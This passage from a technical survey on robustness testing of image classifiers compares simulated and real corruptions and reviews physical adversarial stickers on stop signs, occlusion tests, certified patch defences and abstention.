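The nine versions of the network rank in nearly the same order on simulated blur as on real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Accuracy on clean images doesn't explain this agreement, because the version with DeepAugment and AugMix was slightly less accurate on them than the ordinary version but did best on both kinds of blur.

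DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected almost three times the true benefit. Small differences in the last column also mean little, since the gap between AugMix and DeepAugment is only two photographs.

The other three collections from the same researchers gave less support to simulation. They trained networks to recognise 20 kinds of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in North America. The ordinary network's error rate was 27.2% there and 28.6% with an older camera, but 56.7% in France, and no kind of altered training image helped much. With photographs of clothing, average performance fell from 77.6 to 55.1 when the size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion changed, and the best method recovered about three points. But altered training images helped with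 paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, where DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues confirmed that gain in their own analysis, measuring 11.2 points of effective robustness. This is weak evidence about surroundings, however, because a painting of a lighthouse is a different object from a lighthouse.

The two groups' results disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Training on images with simulated changes helped classifiers handle real blur and unfamiliar textures, but barely helped with foreign shopfronts or ordinary new photographs.

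### Photographing the same picture under different camera settings

The causes of blur in photographs from Flickr are unknown. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes how Baek, Park and colleagues controlled the causes by building a dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and a camera. They showed 2,000 pictures on the screen and photographed each one with the lamps on and off, varying the shutter speed, the size of the lens opening and the sensor's sensitivity to light. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

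A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on basic alterations, such as shifted colours, scored 51.7% on the simulated corruptions of ImageNet-C and 50.4% on the real photographs of ImageNet-ES. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised the ImageNet-C score to 57.4%, but the ImageNet-ES score fell slightly to 49.1%. The fall may be due to chance, because the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures, but the improvement on simulated corruptions evidently did not extend to real changes of exposure.

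Training on real photographs worked better, raising accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Some of that gain may have occurred because the training and test photographs were taken in the same room, with the same screen and camera. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by less than one percentage point.

A screen also gives off its own light, so switching off a lamp changes its appearance less than it would change a real mug's. Baek and colleagues list this among their limitations. Barbu and colleagues discarded the photographs of screens that some of their workers had sent in, because they were very easy for classifiers.

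### Real fog, snow and night

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison for weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. All the networks had trained on the same clear photographs. The researchers tested them on those scenes with ImageNet-C's 15 simulated corruptions applied at level 3, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

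| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, although they acknowledge that synthetic fog and brightness are not. They also found that a network's score on its single worst corruption predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did.

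The correlation of 0.76 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it compares raw scores. Suppose the clean scores of a group of networks have a standard deviation of 8 points. Simulated weather lowers each score by an amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, and real weather lowers it by another, entirely unrelated amount with the same spread. The raw scores in the two kinds of weather would still have a correlation of

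$$\frac{8^2}{8^2 + 4^2} = 0.8$$

even though the damage from simulated weather predicted nothing about the damage from real weather. The shared clean score does all the work, which is exactly the problem that effective robustness was meant to solve.

The same bias makes the low correlation for fog more convincing. Good networks should do better in both real and simulated fog, yet their scores on the two are barely correlated, probably because the fog in ImageNet-C does not thicken with distance. It is less surprising that the brightness corruption failed to predict performance at night, because it makes pictures lighter. It is harder to explain why simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Apparently, a corruption can be a useful predictor even if it doesn't look much like the real condition.

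Later work has drawn stronger conclusions from this result than it supports. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and concludes that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. *DispBench* (2025) calls it "a safe assumption" that the finding extends to another vision task, but doesn't test this. The differences between snow, fog and night within segmentation are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

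*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, uses simulation more carefully. Its developers measured two visual features in photographs of real rain and two in photographs of real snow. They then set every level of simulated weather so that these features fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. They state that this checks only appearance, not whether the same models do best in real weather. They also compared the models' rankings under 23 corruptions. Only eight of the 253 pairs of corruptions gave rankings with a correlation of 0.80 or more. If rankings differ this much between simulated conditions, an average over those conditions is unlikely to represent every real one.

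### Larger models and more training data

How testers produce the pictures would matter much less if newer models coped with all conditions. Taori and colleagues found that only more training data helped across several kinds of real photographs, and the gain was small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a network trained on 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy, while an ordinary network that started out equally accurate would have lost 8.6. Another network trained on the same images gained nothing.

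Baek and colleagues tested more recent models on ImageNet-ES, including OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from a selected collection of unlabeled pictures.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Accuracy on the original pictures (%) | Average over 27 camera settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.2 million | 86.3 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
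| SwinV2-B | 88 | 1.2 million | 92.0 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 | 2 billion | 94.3 | 71.0 | 92.7 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 | 2 billion | 94.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-b | 90 | 142 million | 93.6 | 73.9 | 92.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | 142 million | 94.7 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Camera settings lowered accuracy by 36 points for ResNet-50 but only 15 for the largest DINOv2. Better accuracy on the original pictures does not fully explain the difference, since OpenCLIP-b and DINOv2-g were almost equal on those pictures but nearly nine points apart on the photographs. Among three models with about the same number of parameters, DINOv2-b did best despite training on far fewer images than OpenCLIP-b, so the choice of images and the training method seem to matter more than the number of images.

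The loss is unlikely to reach zero, because some settings produced pictures so dark or washed out that the object was no longer visible. The last column suggests that better camera settings can make up for using a smaller network. EfficientNet-B0, which has only 5 million parameters, scored 83.8% at its best camera setting, compared with 79.1% for OpenCLIP-h when the camera chose its own exposure. Baek and colleagues picked the best setting after seeing the test results, so a camera in use would gain less.

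A broader survey of scale reaches a similar answer, although it relies mostly on computed changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six families of alteration, including coloured geometric masks, ImageNet-C and artistic renditions, and measured the share of correctly labelled images that became wrong. With *x* training images, that share was on average

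$$55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

per cent. Ten times more data therefore lowers it by about 3 points, and the full range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers it from 36 to 23%. Ten times more parameters lowered it by 13 points. These two figures partly count the same improvement, because the larger models usually had more training images as well.

The formula describes an average, and individual models differed widely from it. The largest DINOv2 had the best result, 10.3%, after training on 142 million images. By the formula, a model would need more than 200 trillion images to do as well. Most of the CLIP models did worse than the formula predicts for the amount of data they were trained on, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of image-text pairs from the web.

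People still did better than the models. Six volunteers sorting pictures into ten categories stayed above 93% accuracy under the heaviest version of one mask, while most of the models in the same comparison deteriorated badly under even the lightest version. Together with Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-human score on rotated objects, these results suggest that scaling up models reduces the problem at different rates for different conditions, so a developer cannot assume that a large model that handles rotation well will also handle fog.

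### What photographs cannot do

Supporters of simulation reply that a real photograph changes too many things at once. ImageNetV2 repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as possible, yet classifiers lost 11 to 14 points on it. A later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, found that correcting for bias in how the pictures were selected reduced the loss to 3.6 points. If a close repetition of the same procedure can produce a spurious loss of that size, then a loss between photographs taken in July and photographs taken in November fog might have little to do with fog. A simulation adds fog to the same photograph, so nothing else can explain the change in the score.

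Recording how each photograph was taken only partly helps to isolate what affects a classifier's score. The shopfront pictures came with the country, the year and the type of camera, so Hendrycks and colleagues could change one of these at a time. But changing the country to France still changes the architecture, lettering and street layout together, and their effects cannot be separated from the score alone.

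Photographs are also slow to collect, especially when they require bad weather. ObjectNet did not depend on the weather, yet about 48% of the 95,824 pictures that workers sent in were still discarded. At the project's estimates of a minute and a half per picture and 10 dollars an hour, the wages come to about 24,000 dollars, not including the cost of checking every image by hand. Fog with 100 metres of visibility may last for two hours on a few mornings a year, and somebody has to photograph signs at every distance in that time.

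Some collections of real photographs also cannot be kept, whereas a simulated test set stays the same for as long as anyone has the files. Google's rules allowed Hendrycks and colleagues to keep each version of the shopfront pictures for only 30 days, which restricted the methods they could compare.

Labels are a less obvious source of error. Labellers may be unable to see the sign in a foggy photograph, and if they drop the pictures they can't read, only the easier ones stay in the test set. One remedy is to record where each sign stands in clear weather and apply that label to the foggy photographs. Categories can also differ between collections. Taori and colleagues attribute part of the scatter in one of their video tests to categories that matched ImageNet's poorly. Critics have found labelling problems in ObjectNet too, although a substantial drop in accuracy remained after allowing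 for them.

### How many photographs a claim needs

Suppose a classifier fails on a share *p* of photographs in some condition. The chance that *n* independent photographs contain no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. This is the 95% limit of about 3/*n* from the earlier estimate for hours of driving, now applied to photographs. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

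The stop-sign property requires 98% accuracy, or a failure rate of at most 2%. By the rule of three, a tester needs 150 photographs without a failure to support that claim for one combination of conditions, since 3/150 is 0.02. Five levels of visibility, four distances, three kinds of daylight, and a clean or dirty lens make 120 combinations, so the tester needs 18,000 photographs to cover them all.

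Even a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 18 mistakes in 18,000 photographs. A sensible plan therefore allows a few failures and uses more photographs to compensate. With one failure, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so a combination needs around 240 photographs. With two, the limit rises to about 6.3/*n*, and the combination needs about 315.

The number of photographs needed depends on what the developer claims. If the developer promises only 98% on average, the tester can draw 150 photographs at random from normal use, in whatever conditions they show. Testing a promise of 98% in each of the 120 combinations takes 120 times as many. Even a large collection such as ObjectNet has few photographs for each combination. Its four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations with about 83 photographs each, so a perfect score in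 one of them would only show that the failure rate there is below 3.6%. Dividing the collection further by the 313 kinds of object gives nearly four combinations for every photograph.

The rule also assumes that the photographs are independent. A burst of 150 frames from one approach to one sign is closer to one trial than to 150, and photographs from a single foggy morning share the same fog, light and dirt on the lens. The 54,000 test photographs that Baek and colleagues took with manual settings show only 1,000 different pictures. A simulator can produce enough images for all 120 combinations overnight, but the resulting limit applies to failures on simulated images. How far it also applies on the road depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones.

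### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the studies above compares real and simulated weather in the same scenes, using classifiers with equal accuracy on clean images. A team could do this by pointing fixed cameras at, say, 200 road signs for a year, with instruments beside the cameras to record visibility. The cameras would photograph each sign in clear air and in fog of several densities. Software would then add fog to the clear photographs, using the measured distance to the sign and the visibility recorded during the real fog.

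The team should also use the cameras to photograph every sign on a second clear day. If accuracy differs by two points between two clear days, a two-point loss in fog can't be attributed to the fog. People would also have to check the foggy photographs so that the team could set aside those in which nobody can make out the sign.

The team would test about 100 classifiers, varied in design and training, on both image sets and calculate each one's effective robustness in simulated and in real fog. With 100 classifiers, an observed correlation of 0.8 between the two measures would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.86. The true uncertainty would be larger because many classifiers share a design or training data. The team should also compare the accuracies themselves at each visibility level. An error of three percentage points hardly matters when choosing between classifiers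 but is too large for checking a pass mark of 98%.

A further trial would test whether training on simulated fog improves performance in real fog, since Taori and colleagues found that a corruption can predict results without being useful in training. The team would train two copies of the same network, one with simulated fog and one without, and compare them on the real photographs.

If both the order and the accuracies matched, testers could simulate most combinations and photograph a few as a check. If only the order matched, they could use simulation to choose a classifier but would need photographs to show that it meets its pass mark. The team would have to repeat the work for night, rain and snow, because the segmentation results give no reason to expect an answer for one kind of weather to hold for another.

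## Stickers, dirt and foliage over the object

Unlike fog, a covering on a sign may have been designed to make a classifier fail. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) examines how leaves of various species, sizes, colours and rotations cause wrong labels when they stick to a sign. Such a leaf may have fallen from a nearby tree or somebody may have put it there deliberately, and the picture is the same either way.

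Researchers disagree about whether a deliberate sticker is one more condition to test for, like mud or snow, or a security matter to handle separately. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, treat it as a security matter. They analyse altered signs by what an attacker can access and do, and put sudden changes of weather in a separate group of road events. Others argue that a classifier receives only pixels and should recognise a partly covered sign regardless of who covered it. The same dispute can arise over ink marks on skin in medical photographs and disguises worn at border checks.

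### Stickers that work from many viewpoints

A sticker pattern that makes a classifier misread a road sign in one photograph may fail in the next, because the car carrying the camera has moved. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore looked for alterations that work across many photographs of a sign, taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Tests of camera position search for a viewpoint that causes an error, but here the viewpoint varies and the search is for a sticker that works from all of them. They made some of the stickers look like graffiti, which most people ignore.

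"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested two classifiers, both trained for the study, one on 17 kinds of US sign and the other on German signs with US stop signs added. In the laboratory, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60° to the side. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone in a car, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, approached at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the altered sign the intended wrong label and gave a clean sign in the same position the right one.

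| Alteration to the stop sign | Classifier | Success in laboratory images | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | US signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These results show that changes of distance and angle do not reliably protect a classifier, but they are weaker evidence about how a car would perform. Fifteen successes in 15 images are compatible with a true success rate of about 82%. The car in the stop-sign example must also recognise the sign from at least 26 metres away, which is farther than any of the laboratory distances. The drive-by test covered more useful distances, but only at low speed.

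Eykholt and colleagues also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the intended label in 70% of cases on the US classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers gave a wrong label, intended or not, in 90% and 100% of cases respectively. This overall error rate matters more for safety, because a car that misses a stop sign is in danger whichever wrong label its classifier gives.

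Many of the wrong labels had low scores. With the black and white stickers, "speed limit 45" reached 0.75, the threshold in the stop-sign property, in only 4 of the 15 laboratory images. A car that ignored labels with lower scores would have avoided the error in the other 11 images, but it still would not have recognised a stop sign. On the German classifier, the wrong speed limit reached 0.75 in 11 of 15 images, so a threshold would have helped much less.

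The tests compared signs with stickers only to clean signs. Also testing signs with ordinary graffiti covering the same area would have shown how much of the effect came from the stickers' design and how much from hiding part of the sign.

### Moving cars and simpler attacks

A car's camera captures whole scenes, so its software needs a detector to find the signs in them. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues printed altered stop signs and filmed them from a car while the detector YOLO ran at two frames per second. YOLO rarely mislabelled the signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. The researchers concluded that a majority vote over successive frames would usually give the right answer.

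They also photographed small printed signs from two distances. For one kind of alteration, YOLO found altered signs 45% as often as clean ones at half a metre and 96% as often at 1.5 metres. But a coarser pattern, made to fool a classifier, had more effect from farther away, cutting detection to 70% of the clean rate at half a metre and to 23% at 1.5 metres.

This was a weak test of the danger, because the patterns had not been designed to survive changes of distance. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, then applied two detectors to Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers argued that cropping a sign closely and shrinking it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's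 own box is rarely so exact, which may disrupt the pattern.

About two months later, in December 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, by Lu, Sibai and Fabry, described a method that fooled both detectors with altered images, and reported that it could also produce physical adversarial examples. Eykholt and colleagues extended their own method to YOLO the same month. The October paper had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Its warning that fooling a detector is very different from fooling a classifier still holds.

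In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that altered signs can fool a network but question why an attacker would use them. Designing a sticker takes expertise, and the sticker may not work on every car. An attacker without any expertise could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over, and a sign lying on the ground is undetectable in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway.

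Gilmer and colleagues concede that a subtle alteration may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. Their argument is strongest against defences that make a classifier worse at reading ordinary signs. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered signs from 99.5% to 99.0%. Over a million of these signs, it causes 5,000 extra errors, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 5,000 equally harmful errors from stickers.

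### What happened with commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on vehicles that people can buy. They tried three published methods of hiding a sign, each in two versions, on four recent models from best-selling US brands. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers on publicly available detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one recognised both), which gave 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car.

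The researchers drove each combination three times, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the clean signs every time. The stickers had no effect in 28 combinations and worked in all three runs of the other two, both with stop signs and the same car. The stickers' overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for stickers tested on networks other than the ones used to design them.

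Three runs without a success rule out little for any single combination, because a sticker that works 63% of the time would still fail all three runs 5% of the time. The low overall success rate is better supported, at least for slow driving in bright sun. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so the test does not show how the cars would have braked.

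They also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is hidden. They put a sign in a car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign.

With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed during the whole approach, because one brief recognition is enough for the car. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If an approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*, then

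$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With five stretches and *x* at 50%, the sign stays hidden throughout 3% of approaches, but a false sign appears at least once in 97%. The usual measure, which averages success over frames, would give 50% for both, which is 47 percentage points too high for the hidden sign and 47 too low for the false one.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this formula to stickers they photographed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. For each method, they used the detector it was designed to fool.

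| Method of hiding a stop sign | Average success against the detector | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, by Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The gap for RP2 is 50 points. It succeeded in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where a car with memory could still recognise the sign. Recognising a stop sign at 5 metres may be too late to brake, so an attack counted as failed could still keep the car from stopping in time. The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If a sticker that works at one distance tends to work at the next, the last column understates how easy it is to hide a sign.

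Memory of stop signs cannot explain all the results on real cars either. No sticker worked on the one car without this memory, and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Other differences in the cars' software must matter, but Wang and colleagues could not examine them.

A later test fits the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two commercial systems accepted designed false signs in 97% of runs, with ten runs per situation. An ordinary copy of a speed limit sign would presumably have worked too, which supports Gilmer and colleagues' point about simpler means. Many researchers still measure success without a vehicle. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, tested stickers for traffic signs on cropped photographs of A4 prints.

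### Testing for accidental coverings

Tests for leaves, dirt and snow usually start with a mask, a shape that software lays over the object. The main setting is the coverage fraction, which is the share of the object that the mask hides. Some testers measure coverage against the whole picture or the rectangle around the object instead, so they have to state which they used. If a sign fills 10% of a picture, a mask that lies entirely on the sign and covers 4% of the picture hides 40% of the sign. With the rectangle, a mask can count as coverage without touching an octagonal sign, because the octagon fills only 83% of the square around it.

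The simplest test enlarges a single mask in steps. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) uses a black rectangle to test a model that estimates which way an object is facing. Accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 74.8% as the rectangle grew to cover 40% of the box around the object, but dropped to 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%. A classifier assigns labels instead of estimating direction, so its accuracy may start to fall sharply at a different level of coverage.

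Researchers often reduce such a curve to the area under it, as *OASIC* (2026) does for classifiers. Joining the published points for the black rectangle with straight lines gives an average accuracy of about 66% from 0 to 80% coverage, but this average hides the steep fall in accuracy at the end of that range. A robustness property should therefore specify the highest coverage it includes and the accuracy required there.

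The mask's shape matters as well as its size, so *Now You See Me* (2023) uses three shapes at each of two fixed sizes, 23% and 33% of the pixels. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares scattered flecks, which imitate snow and rain, with solid shapes such as bars. Flecks interrupt the object's outline everywhere, while a bar leaves whole parts intact. All four models in the paper's comparison of model sizes did worse with flecks. The smallest scored 44 to 47% on flecks and 59 to 69% on solid shapes, measured as normalised area under the curve.

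Real foliage has a similar effect. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, tested people and classifiers on real and artificial coverings. Newer networks built on transformers, the design behind most language models, were only modestly less accurate than people overall. But when objects were seen through gaps in leaves or fences, many networks lost much more accuracy than people did. *OASIC* reports that vegetation and rubble reduce accuracy more than smoke or plain grey, apparently because their texture distracts the classifier. Black or grey rectangles, the easiest masks to program, are therefore among those that reduce accuracy least.

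It also matters which part of the object is covered. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposes measuring the fraction of an object where covering a small part sharply lowers the classifier's score. If hiding a dog's head often has this effect, the tester should include pictures of dogs with their heads behind a post.

To test a car's classifier, I would base the simulated coverings on those found on the roads where the car will drive. A team could photograph several hundred signs in autumn and winter, record the position, area and material of every leaf, patch of snow and piece of graffiti, and use these records to generate test images. It would also need photographs of real covered signs to check the results. Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and Shaiakhmetov (2025), in *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, published 5,746 images of fully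 visible and partly covered signs. Their network reached 96% accuracy on this mixture, but its accuracy on the covered signs alone could be much lower.

### Guarantees against a patch of limited size

Masks can also produce a guarantee against deliberate stickers. *MRCert* (2026) defines the images that the guarantee has to cover. Let *x* be the clean image and *P* a grid with a 1 for each pixel inside one permitted square and a 0 elsewhere. An altered image *x′* then has the form

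$$x' = (1-P)\odot x + P\odot z$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and *z* is any picture at all. The attacker controls everything inside the square and nothing outside it.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a defence called PatchCleanser, which uses a set of masks large enough for at least one of them to hide the whole patch, wherever it is. The program classifies the picture under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer, because one of the masked pictures contained none of the attacker's pixels. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture that produced a minority answer and tries every possible second mask on it. It accepts the minority answer only if the answer stays the same under every second mask. Otherwise, it keeps the majority answer.

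To certify a test image, the developer checks that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If it does, a wrong minority answer is always rejected, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right label. The right answer is accepted if it came from the picture whose first mask hid the patch. With 36 masks, for example, the check takes 666 classifications per image, or about 3.3 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. In use, a picture on which all the answers agree takes only 36 classifications, or 0.18 seconds.

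On ImageNet, PatchCleanser correctly labelled 83.9% of clean images and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, that patch is about 32 by 32 pixels. If a stop sign 76 centimetres wide filled the picture, the patch would be a sticker 11 centimetres across. The guarantee would not extend to the several stickers that Eykholt and colleagues used, because one mask might not cover them all.

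A certified rate of 62.1% is far below the 98% in the stop-sign property, but telling a few dozen signs apart should be easier than sorting images into 1,000 categories. The certified rate also measures something different from accuracy with random masks, because it accounts for every position of the patch and every pattern inside it.

### One covering, two properties

Take a covering that hides at most 4% of a stop sign. If it arrives by chance, the relevant figure is an average over the positions *r* and appearances *q* that occur on real signs. If somebody chooses both, the relevant figure is the share of signs that the classifier recognises whatever the choice:

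$$A_{\text{chance}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,q)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x_{r,q})=y\}\big], \qquad A_{\text{chosen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{r,q}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x_{r,q})=y\}\Big]$$

Here $x_{r,q}$ is the picture with the covering in place, *D* is the distribution of accidental coverings, and **1** equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is inside the average because an attacker can choose a different position for each sign.

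Suppose a tester divides each of 100 signs into 25 squares and covers one square at a time with the same grey patch. Every sign has exactly one square where the patch causes a wrong label, and these weak squares are spread evenly over the 25 positions.

| What the tester measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all signs and positions | 96% |
| Lowest accuracy at any one position, used on every sign | 96% |
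| Share of signs recognised at every position | 0% |

The average is correct for leaves that land at random, yet somebody who knew the weak squares could defeat the classifier on every sign. Stated as properties, the two requirements might read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

- *In daylight photographs of stop signs 26 to 60 metres away, with debris covering up to 4% of the sign as recorded on real roads, the classifier ranks "stop sign" highest in at least 98% of images.*
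- *For at least 90% of the same photographs, the classifier ranks "stop sign" highest wherever one square sticker covers up to 4% of the sign, and whatever pattern the sticker carries.*

The same records can be used to estimate both the average and the worst case. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified defence for classifiers that give a picture several labels, lists which patch positions are protected and uses the list to find the most vulnerable one. The share of protected positions, weighted by how often debris lands on each, gives a cautious estimate of the average. If even one position is unprotected, the image has no certificate against a patch placed at a chosen position. Certification gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a search for harmful stickers gives an upper bound. If a search defeats the classifier on 20% of signs and the developer can certify 62%, the true share that withstands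 every permitted sticker is between 62% and 80%.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Every outdoor system needs a test for accidental coverings, since leaves and snow will occur. Whether a car also needs a test that reports the worst result across chosen positions depends on how much harm a designed sticker adds to what debris and missing signs already cause. None of the experiments above measured that added harm on a complete vehicle.

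In a suitable trial, several cars would approach stop signs on a closed track at normal speeds, and testers would record whether each car stopped. Each sign would be tested clean, with ordinary debris on it, with a designed sticker covering the same area as the debris, and under a bag. If a car completed 60 independent runs in one of these conditions without a failure, its failure rate in that condition would be below about 5% by the rule of three.

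| Result of the trial | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Cars fail to stop at bagged signs as often as at signs with designed stickers | Improve how the car handles missing signs first |
| Designed stickers cause no more failures than debris of the same area | Test the average over accidental coverings |
| Designed stickers cause clearly more failures than both debris and bags | Test the minimum over chosen positions as well |

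Even a car that copes well with missing signs can fail if a sticker makes it read a stop sign as a speed limit. The trial should therefore include stickers that change how a sign is classified, which Wang and colleagues left for later work, as well as stickers that hide the sign.

Records of past tampering would be a weaker guide. Even if they showed that nobody had yet used such stickers on a public road, someone who found a design that worked could publish the file, and others could print it the same day.

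## Whether a system should withstand a bad image or refuse it

If a car's software cannot read a snow-covered sign, it can record the label as unknown and slow down instead of guessing. This is called abstention. The system refuses to answer and instead requests a new image, a human check or a handover. Most of the tests so far would count a refusal as a failure, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

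*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes two positions. Some researchers expect a classifier to label an object correctly however much its surroundings change the image, and to refuse only objects outside its categories. Others argue that some changes make the task impossible even when the object belongs to a known category, so the system should refuse those images. Damage to an image ranges from harmless to ruinous, and researchers have not agreed on how much justifies refusal.

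The argument for demanding accuracy is that a classifier can too easily avoid errors by refusing. If it refused every foggy picture, it would never mislabel a sign in fog, but it would be useless on foggy mornings when people drive without difficulty. Others argue for refusal because training cannot restore information that never reached the sensor. When fog hides a sign completely, any label is a guess, and acting on it may be more dangerous than having no label.

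### How refusal works

Software can compute an image quality score from the picture alone, for example by measuring brightness or sharpness, and refuse any picture that scores below a set limit. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes a trained version, which compares each image with undamaged reference images. It detects departures from normal conditions but does not predict whether the answer is right. A system that relies on a quality score can therefore reject a dim picture of a large sign that the classifier would have read correctly. It can also accept a picture of a sign with a sticker designed to fool the classifier, because the picture may be bright and sharp.

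A confidence threshold uses the classifier's own output. The network turns its raw scores $z_k$ into probabilities that add up to 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the system answers only when the highest probability reaches a threshold, it would answer here with a threshold of 75% and refuse with one of 90%. Because the probabilities always add up to 100%, one label can get a high value even if the picture is completely black.

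Detectors for unfamiliar inputs compare a network's internal representation of an image with its representations of familiar images. A common measure of their quality is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *DisCoPatch* (2025) reports results for a detector called MOODv2. Its AUROC for telling foggy images from clean ones rose from 0.70 at severity 1 to 0.97 at severity 5, but for changes in brightness it rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

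Classifiers sometimes label unfamiliar images correctly, so a simple confidence score can detect errors better than a measure of how unfamiliar an image is. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared ways of detecting a network's errors on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The network's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance from typical examples of the predicted class and 0.881 for a combination of distance and two confidence measures. The study tested only one network on clean images, so the ranking could change in fog.

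### Coverage and errors among the answers

Refusal requires two figures. Coverage is the share of images that the system answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong:

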